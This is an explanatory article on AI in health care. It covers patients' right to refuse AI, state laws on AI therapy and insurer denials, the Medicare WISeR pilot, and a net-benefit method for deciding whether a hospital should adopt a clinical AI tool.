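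Holm and the philosopher Thomas Ploug defend the right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning on three grounds:

- Doctors help patients to work out what they want and to act on it.
- AI systems can be biased, and their reasoning can be hard to inspect.
- Patients may reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society.

A better machine would weaken the complaint about bias and might help patients form their preferences. But it would not remove the worry about society, because a patient could accept that the machine is more accurate and still not want to help bring about a health service without doctors.

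Critics of that last ground point out that hospitals would have to judge which patients' worries were reasonable. They would rather base the right on personal autonomy, since adults can already refuse treatment for religious reasons, or for no reason at all. They would also limit the right where a refusal would cost too much, deprive other patients of care, or force a doctor to cause needless harm.

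The MASAI breast screening trial gives an idea of how much more work radiologists would have if patients refused AI. Radiologists made about 2.07 readings per woman under the standard system and 1.15 with AI. If one in ten of the 53,043 women in the AI group had refused it, radiologists would have made about 4,900 more readings, an increase of 8%. A screening programme could probably manage that. If half of the women had refused, the increase would have been 40%, and other patients might have had to wait longer for their scans.

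A second opinion may be easier to provide. Ploug and Holm (2022) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that patients should have a right to one, but not necessarily from a physician. A second AI system could give it if the two systems don't share the same flaws. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later commentary in which Ploug and colleagues say patients should also be able to request an explanation and withdraw consent.

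The principle of autonomy also applies to patients who prefer AI. Someone who would rather discuss a drinking problem with a chatbot than with a doctor is making a choice about their own care, and laws that reserve the task for people take that choice away.

### Laws on AI therapy and treatment

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest American laws on AI in therapy. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions, or produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Neighbouring fields have looser rules, and other states have set different limits.

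| Law | What it forbids | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy by AI, and therapeutic decisions by AI alone | Help with scheduling, billing and notes, with written consent if AI records or transcribes sessions | General chatbots that people use for comfort but nobody sells as therapy |
| Nevada, 2025 | Claims that an AI system can provide mental health care | Administrative help for therapists | What users ask a general chatbot to do |
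| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots that hide that they are AI, and the sale of users' health data | Mental health chatbots that follow the rules | How effective a chatbot has to be |
| California, in force since 2025 | Denial, delay or alteration of care by an insurer's AI on grounds of medical necessity | AI that helps a qualified human reviewer | How thoroughly the reviewer has to check |

The Illinois ban applies even to a chatbot that proves as good as a therapist. Supporters can point to dangers such as the chatbot that the American National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help. But the law still lets people confide in a general chatbot, which may have been tested less for this purpose than a specialised product that the law keeps off the market.

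Other countries have general rules. China's 2022 rules for online medicine forbid AI from replacing a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically. Italy's 2025 AI law leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to health professionals. European data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It helps patients little if a doctor takes a real part in the decision, so it does not give them a general right to refuse AI.

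American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A successful lawsuit could block a state law, though the order itself cannot repeal one.

### What doctors' organisations want

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted several policies on AI in 2026. In June it described AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker" and called for physicians to oversee all its uses in patient care. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the AMA wants regulations to put physicians in charge of any use of AI in health care. In August the AMA published a framework in which it insists that doctors remain central to care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026).

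The AMA's October framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, sounds more open to change. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that under the framework AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. That month the AMA also called for clear accountability when clinical AI causes harm. In November, however, it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which its press release summed up as "don't call it doctor". Under these positions, an AI system could gain more responsibility through evidence but could not receive a medical licence.

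A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it and the state agreed. A March resolution to the AMA (2026) proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care. It also proposed barring the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing boards, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

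On 1 October 2026, six organisations issued a joint statement, which appears on the American College of Physicians' website as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The six were the American Medical Association (AMA), the American College of Physicians, the American College of Surgeons, and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, and obstetricians and gynaecologists. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for AI, which presents the technology as an aid to doctors rather than a replacement. Such statements can influence lawmakers and courts but have no legal force.

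Doctors have a financial interest in keeping these decisions for themselves, because their income and status depend partly on them. The AMA also campaigns against letting nurse practitioners work more independently, although a 2018 Cochrane review of trials concluded that trained nurses probably provide care as good as doctors' for many primary care patients, and possibly better. This history justifies examining the AMA's arguments closely, but it doesn't refute them. AI companies and insurers gain from the opposite policy, and on insurance denials the interests of doctors and patients often coincide.

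### When insurers use AI to refuse treatment

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. California law lets AI assist with this, but only a physician or another qualified professional may judge care medically unnecessary. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a post on Artificer Health's company blog, reports that Washington, Texas and Arizona also have laws against denials by AI alone. States generally cannot apply these laws to traditional Medicare or to the health plans that large employers fund themselves.

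Requiring a human decision does not guarantee that anyone thinks about the case, and it gives patients little protection if no one does. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests, and the doctors signed the rejections for mismatches in batches. Cigna said that the program was not AI and was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

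Human reviewers also make mistakes when they have more time. Federal inspectors reported in 2022 that 13% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused met Medicare's coverage rules. (Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare.) A more accurate machine could prevent some wrongful refusals. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that some of these insurers say AI supports clinical decisions and reduces paperwork, but that some reports link it to high denial rates.

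If an AI system outperformed human reviewers, the best-supported restriction may be to let it approve clear requests within seconds but require a person to review any refusal. Patients who are refused need a person to question and a way to appeal, while an approval rarely needs explaining. Insurers would still have to audit the quick approvals, because approving a useless or dangerous treatment can also do harm.

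### The Medicare pilot in six states

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), private insurers routinely use prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare rarely did before WISeR.

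Medicare's prior authorization model is meant to test whether AI can speed up reviews of services vulnerable to fraud and waste, and to spare patients care they don't need (RISE Health's *New report*). The services include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain, and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The companies doing the reviews are paid according to how much they reduce unnecessary services and Medicare's spending (American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*), so a company can gain by refusing a request it should have approved.

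Providers soon complained. Sen. Maria Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system in April:

| Type of request | Time to approval before the pilot | Time to approval during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 day | 15–20 days |
| Standard | 3 days | 15–20 days |

Almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for steroid injections in the spine. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* also reports that more than 18,600 people in Washington state received services in 2024 that now need approval. In a letter that Rep. DelBene's office (2026) released in June, members of Congress described refusals, long waits and extra paperwork. The digital rights group EFF sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages, which it says show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm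 to patients.

Much of this evidence comes from critics of the pilot or from hospitals that lose income when Medicare refuses a claim. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* reports that the Washington data cover only three hospital systems with 16 locations. None of these figures shows how many refusals were wrong. A wait of more than two weeks for urgent care is still serious, particularly in a programme designed to save time.

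The government has a reasonable case for reviewing these services. CMS says Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, which is hard to explain by a rise in wounds. In a 2002 trial by Bruce Moseley and colleagues, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis relieved pain no better than a sham operation, so refusing such surgery can protect a patient from pointless risk. CMS also says that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request, that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed, and that emergency care is exempt.

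Better AI alone would not fix the reported problems. Software doesn't need 15 days to read a file, so most of the delay probably comes from staffing, missing documents or review procedures. Replacing the AI with people would not remove the incentive to refuse, because a doctor who works for the same company faces the same pressure. CMS could instead pay companies for correct decisions, publish how often appeals succeed, and penalise late answers. The AMA has asked for insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind each refusal, and for audits every year and after any significant change to a model. These measures would be useful whether a person or AI makes the decision.

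### Decisions at the end of life

Patients who can speak for themselves may refuse life support, whatever a doctor or a machine recommends. The difficult cases involve patients who can no longer express a wish. Relatives usually try to say what the patient would have wanted, but they are often wrong. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other chosen representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time.

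Some ethicists have proposed a computer model that would predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people, or from the patient's own writing. If the model were right 80% of the time (an invented figure), 12 more patients in every 100 would receive the care they would have chosen. That would be a substantial gain, so it would be odd to reject the model out of respect for patients' wishes.

But many patients care about who decides as well as what the decision is. In 2000 Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported on two groups of seriously ill or very old Americans. In one group 71%, and in the other 78%, would want their family and doctor to make decisions about resuscitation if they could no longer decide themselves, rather than follow the preferences they had stated. Even a perfect prediction of a patient's preference would not justify overruling those families. A prediction could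 still help them, by showing a son who feels guilty about stopping treatment that his mother would probably have agreed.

Li also urges caution because some decisions cannot be undone. An irreversible choice can't be changed when more information arrives, so it requires greater certainty than a reversible one. This is a strong argument for delay when a prognosis is uncertain, especially because withdrawing life support can make a wrong prediction of death come true. But the argument applies equally to a doctor's decision, and a hospital could build a waiting period into a machine's rules.

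A small German study shows one way to keep people in charge. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 17 cancer patients to two small language models that ran on an ordinary laptop. The ethics committee required the specialists to reach their own decision before they saw the models' advice. They could then change it only if the advice revealed something they had missed or misjudged. This happened once, when a model's output showed that nobody had followed up an unexpected finding on a scan.

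One model agreed with the specialists in 16 of the 17 cases about whether to aim for a cure or give palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease. The specialists aimed for a cure in 15 cases, so a program that always recommended a cure would have agreed almost as often. The other model agreed in 10 cases and made no clear recommendation in the remaining seven. Specialists reported potentially dangerous information in 27% of their ratings of the first model's advice and 17% of their ratings of the second's. Larger models would probably do better, but agreement between a model and specialists still wouldn't show that either had understood what the patient wanted.

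AI can help identify which patients doctors should ask about their wishes, while leaving the choice of care to the patients. Christopher Manz and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this approach at American cancer clinics with more than 20,000 patients. A model identified patients at high risk of dying within six months, and the clinics reminded oncologists to discuss those patients' wishes with them. Among high-risk patients, the share who had such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Of those who died, 7.5% received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 10.4% without the reminders. Admissions to hospices and intensive care did not change significantly.

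### The harm of withholding AI

A rule that keeps a useful tool from patients can harm them just as a bad tool can, but the victims are harder to see, and nobody sues over a diagnosis that an unavailable machine would have made. Where clinicians are scarce, the alternative to AI is often no care. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the government classes as short of mental health professionals, and in many poorer countries the nearest doctor may be a day's journey away.

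Suppose 1,000 people have a treatable illness, but only 300 can see a clinician. If clinicians recognise it in 90% of cases, 270 people get the right diagnosis. An AI system that recognises it in only 60% of cases would find another 420 among the 700 people without a clinician. If 200 of the 300 then switched to the AI because it was cheaper, the number of correct diagnoses would fall by 60 to 630, still more than the 270 without AI. These invented figures leave out false alarms and people who stay at home because they were falsely reassured by a wrong result. They also assume that treatment is available after diagnosis.

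Trial evidence supports part of this argument. Risa Wolf and colleagues randomised 164 young Americans with diabetes to either an immediate eye check by an autonomous AI system or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been checked, compared with 22% of the others. The trial did not show that the AI saved anyone's sight, but specialists cannot treat eye damage in patients they never see. In its 2021 recommendations, the World Health Organization said tuberculosis programmes could use software instead of human readers for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, partly because many places have too few radiologists.

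The evidence on therapy is more limited. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with mental health problems either used a specially built chatbot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Among chatbot users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, much more than among those on the waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. Still, many people who need therapy are on a waiting list, and a company could not offer them this chatbot as therapy in Illinois.

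Supporters of restrictions reply that a cheap machine may become the only care poor patients get, while richer ones keep their doctors. Governments might also train fewer clinicians if AI seems to fill the gap. These fairness concerns are serious, but they don't justify leaving patients without care now. A health service could permit AI where there is no clinician and set a date to review whether it has hired more clinicians. It would also have to test the tool with the people who will use it, since chatbots that do well on written cases can do much worse with the public.

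Some places already let AI act with little supervision. ChestLink, a European system certified in 2022, can report on chest X-rays it classes as normal without a radiologist reading them. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions by itself. The pilot excludes opioids and other drugs with a high risk of abuse, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance for the AI.

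Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets is at risk. But a renewal is a chance for a doctor to notice that the patient no longer needs the drug or has developed a side effect. To find out whether patients benefit overall, Utah would have to compare missed doses and harmful renewals among similar patients with and without the system.

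## How to decide whether a clinical problem needs AI

Where law and ethics permit an AI tool, a hospital still has to decide whether it needs one. British public bodies, Stanford's hospital system and NICE, England's guideline body, have published procedures for this. All start from the problem rather than the technology. They differ on whether anyone has to test the AI against something simpler, and they mostly leave hospitals to judge how large an improvement has to be to justify using AI. Net benefit, the measure that weights false alarms by their harm, can help with that judgement.

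### British government guidance

In its AI playbook, the UK Government (2025) tells public bodies to focus on problems that "can only be solved by AI" or where AI has significant advantages over existing techniques. It says officials should ask whether ordinary methods would fail because there is too much data, the task is too complicated, or the answer is needed in real time. It also advises against using AI on its own where it could harm someone's health.

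NHS England's *Understanding if digital technologies or AI are the right solution* gives hospitals similar advice, as best practice rather than law. They should map how care works now, find out what is going wrong, and quantify the improvement they expect. If the technology may bring only small improvements, they might reconsider whether they need it. They should also consider whether they can test the tool on their own past records and then run a pilot. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* states that "choosing not to use AI can be the right decision."

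A manager can answer all of these questions without testing anything. For example, someone who thinks NEWS is out of date could write that a new ward alert has significant advantages without comparing the two on the same patients. There appears to be no public record of how often the guidance has led anyone to drop a project.

### Stanford's assessment of six tools

Stanford Health Care assesses every AI system before using it. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which is called FURM, short for fair, useful and reliable AI models.

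In the first stage, staff define the problem and look for existing alternatives. They simulate how much good the tool would do with the staff available, compare its cost with that of current care, and interview clinicians, developers and patient representatives about ethical concerns. They can do all this before anyone has built the model. The second stage covers how the tool would fit into the hospital's computers and daily work. In the third, the hospital runs the model without showing anyone its output, then switches it on, sometimes for a randomly chosen group. Staff also write a plan for monitoring the model and for updating or retiring it.

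Only two of the first six proposals went ahead:

| Proposed use of AI | Patients affected a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improving documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Went ahead |
| Finding narrowed arteries in the legs | about 1,400 | Went ahead |
| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans | about 5,800 | Did not advance, although it could pay for itself |
| Detecting sepsis that began in hospital | about 2,700 | Did not advance; needed outside money |
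| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Did not advance; the extra nurses cost too much for so few patients |
| Spotting heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | Did not advance; too few patients for the cost |

The procedure can therefore stop a project, but Callahan and colleagues give scale and cost as the reasons. They do not report rejecting any of the six because a simpler tool did as well. The coding tool went ahead even though the assessors warned that it could raise patients' bills. The team assessed only the ethics of using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients, so that pilot could begin without a formal estimate of usefulness or cost.

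*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises the Stanford procedure for not basing the decision to go ahead or stop on a specific test of a model's performance. A fixed pass mark would make decisions more consistent but would be hard to set, because the accuracy a tool needs depends on what staff do with its output. Even without one, a formal assessment can save work. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, says in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) that hospitals without such an assessment can end up "doing pilot after pilot that goes nowhere".

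### NICE's standards and its verdicts

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, contains 21 voluntary standards for software that the NHS might buy, whether or not it uses AI. To meet them, a company has to describe current care, explain how its product would change it, and compare the product's expected effects on health, costs and staff with those of current care. The company's estimates can rest on expert opinion if nothing better exists.

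The rules for studies are looser. NICE calls for a comparison with current NHS care only when a product treats a condition. The maker of a diagnostic tool or a ward alert can submit an accuracy study instead, although NICE warns that accuracy alone does not show that a diagnosis helps the patient. A company could meet this standard with a new deterioration model it had never tested against NEWS.

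NICE decides whether to recommend products in evaluations separate from the framework, and it often decides that they are not ready yet. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, it said that 13 products needed more research, including ChestLink, which can report normal X-rays by itself elsewhere in Europe. Hospitals could still get the products through companies, research projects or money from outside the core NHS budget. The government had already announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, with chest X-rays as one of its priorities, so NICE's decision slowed routine adoption but did not keep the software out of hospitals.

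NICE was more favourable towards AI for polyp detection in colonoscopy. The NHS can use five products while researchers collect more evidence over four years, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer*.

*NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues of NICE, found that 23 of 27 published evaluations recommended at least some of the products. An earlier count, *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that 10 of 16 recommendations limited AI to research. The newer count includes apps without AI and treats conditional approval as a recommendation, which probably explains much of the difference. It also found that the most common essential evidence gap, in 15 evaluations, was about effectiveness, either because nobody had compared the product with standard care or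 because the studies were too short.

### How net benefit works

When NHS England advises hospitals to think again about small improvements, it leaves them to decide what counts as small. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to measure this in 2006, by putting correct flags and false alarms on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and N the number of patients. The last term, p, is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors would treat a patient with a 10% risk but not one with a 9% risk, p is 10%.

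The fraction p/(1 − p) follows from that choice. Among ten patients with a 10% risk, one has the condition and nine do not. If treating all ten is only just worthwhile, the benefit to the one must equal the total harm to the nine. Each false positive therefore does one ninth (0.1/0.9) as much harm as a true positive does good.

In this invented case, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition, and p is 10%:

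| Invented figures | Simple score | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 30 | 33 |
| False alarms | 150 | 140 |
| Calculation | 0.030 − 0.150/9 | 0.033 − 0.140/9 |
| Net benefit | 0.0133 | 0.0174 |

The AI's net benefit is 0.0041 higher than the score's. For every 1,000 patients, switching from the score to the AI would find three more cases and raise ten fewer false alarms, which together do as much good as finding about four more cases with no extra false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the score alone provides about three-quarters of the AI's net benefit.

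If an AI catches 33 cases among 1,000 patients and a simpler score catches 30, the difference could easily be luck, so a hospital could not conclude from those patients that the AI is better. Suppose the AI catches eight cases that the score misses, and the score catches five that the AI misses. Researchers would need about 560 cases, or more than 11,000 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

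### Decision curves

The right value of p, the risk at which a tool flags a patient, depends on what follows the flag. A 2% risk may be enough to justify having a nurse check the patient again, while a drug with serious side effects might need a risk of 20%. As p rises, a tool should flag fewer people, which changes the numbers of cases found and false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit at each plausible value of p for each tool, for treating everyone and for treating no one. Hu and colleagues describe it as a common way to judge whether a prediction model is useful in practice.

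The next table gives three points on such a curve for the invented hospital, in net true positives per 1,000 patients. Cases found and false alarms are in brackets.

| p | Treat everyone | Simple score | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.6 | 35.4 (46 and 520) | 35.6 (46 and 510) |
| 10% | −55.6 | 13.3 (30 and 150) | 17.4 (33 and 140) |
| 20% | −187.5 | 4.5 (12 and 30) | 8.8 (17 and 33) |

If a flag leads only to a quick check by a nurse, the AI is barely better than the score, and checking every patient does almost as much good. If it leads to a risky drug, the AI does nearly twice as much good as the score. Doctors who disagree about p would still agree that the AI is better here, though not on whether the improvement is worth paying for. With other figures, the better tool could depend on p. Clinicians should therefore agree on a range for p before they see the results, or they may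 pick a value that favours the product they like.

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value. If two of the AI's three extra cases were harmless cancers, they should be counted as false alarms, and its lead at the 10% threshold would fall from 4.1 to 1.9.

An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients. The same totals could break down like this:

| Invented figures | Simple score | AI model |
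|---|---|---|
| 800 majority patients, 40 with the condition | 24 found, 120 false alarms | 29 found, 100 false alarms |
| 200 minority patients, 10 with the condition | 6 found, 30 false alarms | 4 found, 40 false alarms |

For the minority, the AI's net benefit is slightly below zero (4 − 40/9 = −0.4), so these patients would be better off if the hospital ignored its flags. They would do better still with the score, which has a net benefit of 2.7. Stanford's assessors had a similar concern about the model for cancer patients. Its developers had trained it on people who came to the emergency department, so it might direct nurses towards patients who already seek care readily.

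### When staff cannot follow up every flag

A model that flags 50 discharged patients for follow-up is no help if nobody is free to follow up with them, to use Shah's example from Stanford HAI's *Deploying AI in Healthcare* (2022). Singh, Shah and Vickers worked out in 2023 how to calculate net benefit when resources are limited.

In the invented hospital, the score flags 180 patients and the AI flags 173. If staff have time for only 50 of them, the result depends on which 50 they see. Here p is still 10%, and the figures are net true positives per 1,000 patients:

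| | Simple score | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see every flagged patient | 13.3 | 17.4 |
| Staff see 50, highest risk first | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Staff see 50, in order of arrival | 3.7 | 5.0 |

When staff see the patients at highest risk first, 50 follow-ups with the AI do as much good as 180 with the score. If staff take patients as they come, the AI adds only 1.3. Asking them to start with the patients who have the highest scores would add 5.2 without new software.

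Staff also need time to check, maintain and explain the AI. On a ward that sees patients in order of arrival, the score becomes the better choice if this work takes as much staff time as 14 of the 50 follow-ups. With the remaining 36 follow-ups, the AI would have a net benefit of 3.6, just below the score's 3.7.

### When the gain does not cover the cost

Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs over $200,000 to build one AI model into a hospital's work. Spread over five years, that is at least $40,000 a year. If the licence and monitoring cost another $60,000 a year (an invented figure), the AI costs at least $100,000 a year more than a score that staff already use.

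A hospital that assesses 10,000 patients a year would gain 41 net true positives at about $2,400 each, while one that assesses 1,000 would gain four at about $24,000 each. If a hospital would pay at most $10,000 for each net true positive, it should keep using the score unless it assesses more than about 2,400 patients a year. Stanford turned down the heart attack tool for much the same reason.

The larger hospital could also spend the money on follow-ups instead of AI. Suppose it has time for 500 follow-ups a year and sees patients in order of arrival, but its score flags 1,800 patients. Spending $100,000 on the other 1,300 follow-ups, at about $77 each, would raise net benefit by 9.6 per 1,000 patients, seven times as much as buying the AI would. In a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, the medical AI researcher Estiri argues that the main harm of poor investments in AI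 will be lost opportunities like this one, rather than the lost money itself.

### When accuracy falls at a new hospital

The AI may lose its advantage at another hospital. If it finds 28 of the 50 cases instead of 33 and still raises 140 false alarms, its net benefit drops to 0.0124, below the score's 0.0133. The score is also the better choice if the AI still finds 33 cases but raises more than 177 false alarms. The first Epic Sepsis Model's performance showed that changes of this size are realistic.

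The score may lose accuracy at the new hospital too. If it finds only 27 cases there, with 150 false alarms, its net benefit is 0.0103, and the AI's is again higher, even though the AI has also declined. A hospital that tests only the AI could therefore reject the better tool. NICE and Stanford both recommend running a model silently on local patients first. Staff can calculate the score for the same patients at the same time.

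### Choosing a fair comparator

In its own evaluations, NICE uses established NHS practice or existing guidance as the comparator, or "no activity" if nothing is currently done. The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to write down exactly what business as usual involves before the AI is introduced. This matters because "usual care" can mean a ward where nurses calculate NEWS every four hours or one where they often forget.

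On a ward where staff sometimes forget to calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), an AI that runs automatically could look excellent mainly because it scores every patient. But a computer can also calculate NEWS automatically. If the hospital compares the AI only with NEWS calculated on paper, it cannot tell how much of the gain came from machine learning and how much from automation. The fairest test would compare the AI with the best simple tool the hospital could realistically use, even if it does not use that tool yet.

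In a clinic where nobody assesses patients, the AI in the invented case adds 17.4 net true positives per 1,000 patients rather than 4.1. Even the version that lost accuracy adds 12.4, so refusing it because a score would do slightly better could leave patients with neither. The score is an alternative only if the clinic has a health worker who can measure blood pressure and add up points. If it does, the clinic could introduce the score for far less money than the AI and gain 13.3. These figures also assume that somebody can treat the patients found to be ill.

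### Eight questions in order

The questions below combine the published procedures with the trials of clinical AI and its alternatives. They are not an official standard, and nobody has tested whether hospitals that use them make better decisions. The questions that are easiest to answer come first, so that a hospital can stop early.

1. What is going wrong, and for how many patients? Staff should be able to describe the problem without mentioning AI. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that people in machine learning tend to choose a problem because "it is a really cool intellectual problem".
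2. Is there already a remedy that staff are not using properly? If a checklist, default order or fixed reminder would solve most of the problem, the hospital should try that first and then measure what remains.
3. What will staff do differently after a flag, and do they have time?
4. What is the fair comparator? It should include current care and the best simple tool that the hospital could run, tested on the same patients as the AI.
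5. How large is the gain? For a tool that flags patients, the hospital can calculate net benefit at values of p that its clinicians chose beforehand, then adjust for the follow-ups staff can manage. For a tool that writes notes, minutes saved and errors made are more suitable measures.
6. Who could be worse off? Possible harms include treatment of harmless disease, wrong advice that staff accept, poorer results for some groups, and longer waits for patients whom the tool did not flag.
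7. Who will look after the tool, and with what money? Shah compares AI to a free pony, which costs nothing to buy but needs a barn and food for life.
8. What result would make the hospital switch it off, and who has the authority to do so?

A lung cancer trial shows why the third question comes before any comparison of accuracy. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes a trial with more than 93,000 chest X-rays, in which using AI to prioritise suspicious ones did not speed up diagnosis. The NHS aims to give patients with a suspicious X-ray a CT scan within 72 hours. Only 477 scans took place in that time, but this figure alone doesn't show how many patients waited too long, because most of the 93,000 people would not have needed a scan. The researchers concluded that hospitals routinely missed the target with or without AI, and that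 hospitals needed to redesign the steps after the X-ray.

Emergency doctors can look for such obstacles before they buy an AI tool. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a statement of expert opinion, advises them to identify exactly when the tool's advice would appear and to check whether staff could act on it, given staffing levels, the queue for CT scans and the alerts they already receive. If a simulation shows no meaningful gain, they can decide against the tool.

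### Deciding in advance when to withdraw a tool

Estiri thinks a hospital should be able to state the criteria for stopping every AI system it runs, and that a hospital that can't has not thought enough about safety. The published procedures only partly meet that expectation. Under NICE's standards, the company and the buyer agree how to report changes in performance. Stanford's plan can include a minimum level of performance, but a system that falls below it may be retrained rather than withdrawn.

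In the invented case, the hospital should withdraw the AI if its net benefit falls below the score's. With false alarms unchanged, this happens when the AI finds 28 or fewer of 50 cases. But a single month's figures would be a poor guide, because even an AI that has not changed has about a 9% chance of finding 28 or fewer in any group of 1,000 patients with 50 cases. A hospital that checked one such group each month would wrongly conclude about once a year that the AI had got worse. With 10,000 patients, the chance of an unchanged AI finding such a low proportion of cases is negligible.

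Once staff act on a tool's flags, a useful tool can also seem to get worse, because treatment prevents the outcomes it predicts. To avoid withdrawing it by mistake, the hospital can hide the flags for a small, randomly chosen group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. This is reasonable while the tool's value is uncertain, but hard to justify once its benefits are proven.

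An AI tool is easier to withdraw if the hospital has something to go back to. A ward that keeps taking the readings for NEWS can return to that score the same day. The hospital should also decide who can switch the tool off, because the manager who bought it may be reluctant to admit that it has failed.

Estiri suggests that the most revealing question to ask a hospital is whether it has ever declined a tool that worked technically but lacked clinical evidence. A history of refusals is a good sign that someone is checking, but it isn't proof. A hospital may have few refusals because it discourages weak proposals early, or many because it rejects good tools.

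### Objections to these tests

Some people object that asking whether a problem "needs" AI sets a higher bar for AI than for other tools, since a hospital can buy a better thermometer without showing that it strictly needs one. Taken literally, a test of necessity would give the wrong answer in the invented case. The hospital would reject the AI because the score already works, and would give up 41 net true positives a year for every 10,000 patients, even if the AI cost almost nothing.

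A fairer test, which can apply to any tool, is whether the expected gain justifies the extra cost and harm. The UK Government's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* says that AI services must meet the same standards as services using other technology. It also says to use AI only for an "evidenced user need", which is fair as long as officials expect the same of a new form or database. A hospital that wants a calculation of net benefit for AI should also ask for one before it introduces a new clinical score. Any model that its supplier keeps updating needs extra monitoring, whether it is an AI model or a regression.

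The procedure can be too expensive. Stanford's team has its own data scientists, ethicists and financial analysts, and it can complete about one stage of an assessment a month. A small rural hospital has no such staff, but it can still answer the first three questions in a meeting, and it could share the testing with similar hospitals nearby. NICE also asks for less evidence when less is at stake, so a company has to prove a clinical effect for a diagnostic tool but not for software that only saves staff time. Without such adjustments, hospitals might spend more on assessing a tool than it could ever cost them.

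AI also improves faster than committees work, so a model that performed worse than a score last year might perform better today. This is a good reason to treat a rejection as temporary. When Stanford's team does not recommend a project, it discusses what would change its recommendation. For the cancer tool, that change was to include patients with more types of cancer. Shah advises hospitals to store and label their own data so that they can repeat a test. With those records, a hospital can compare a new model with the old score without starting again, though it would still have to check that staff can act on the result.
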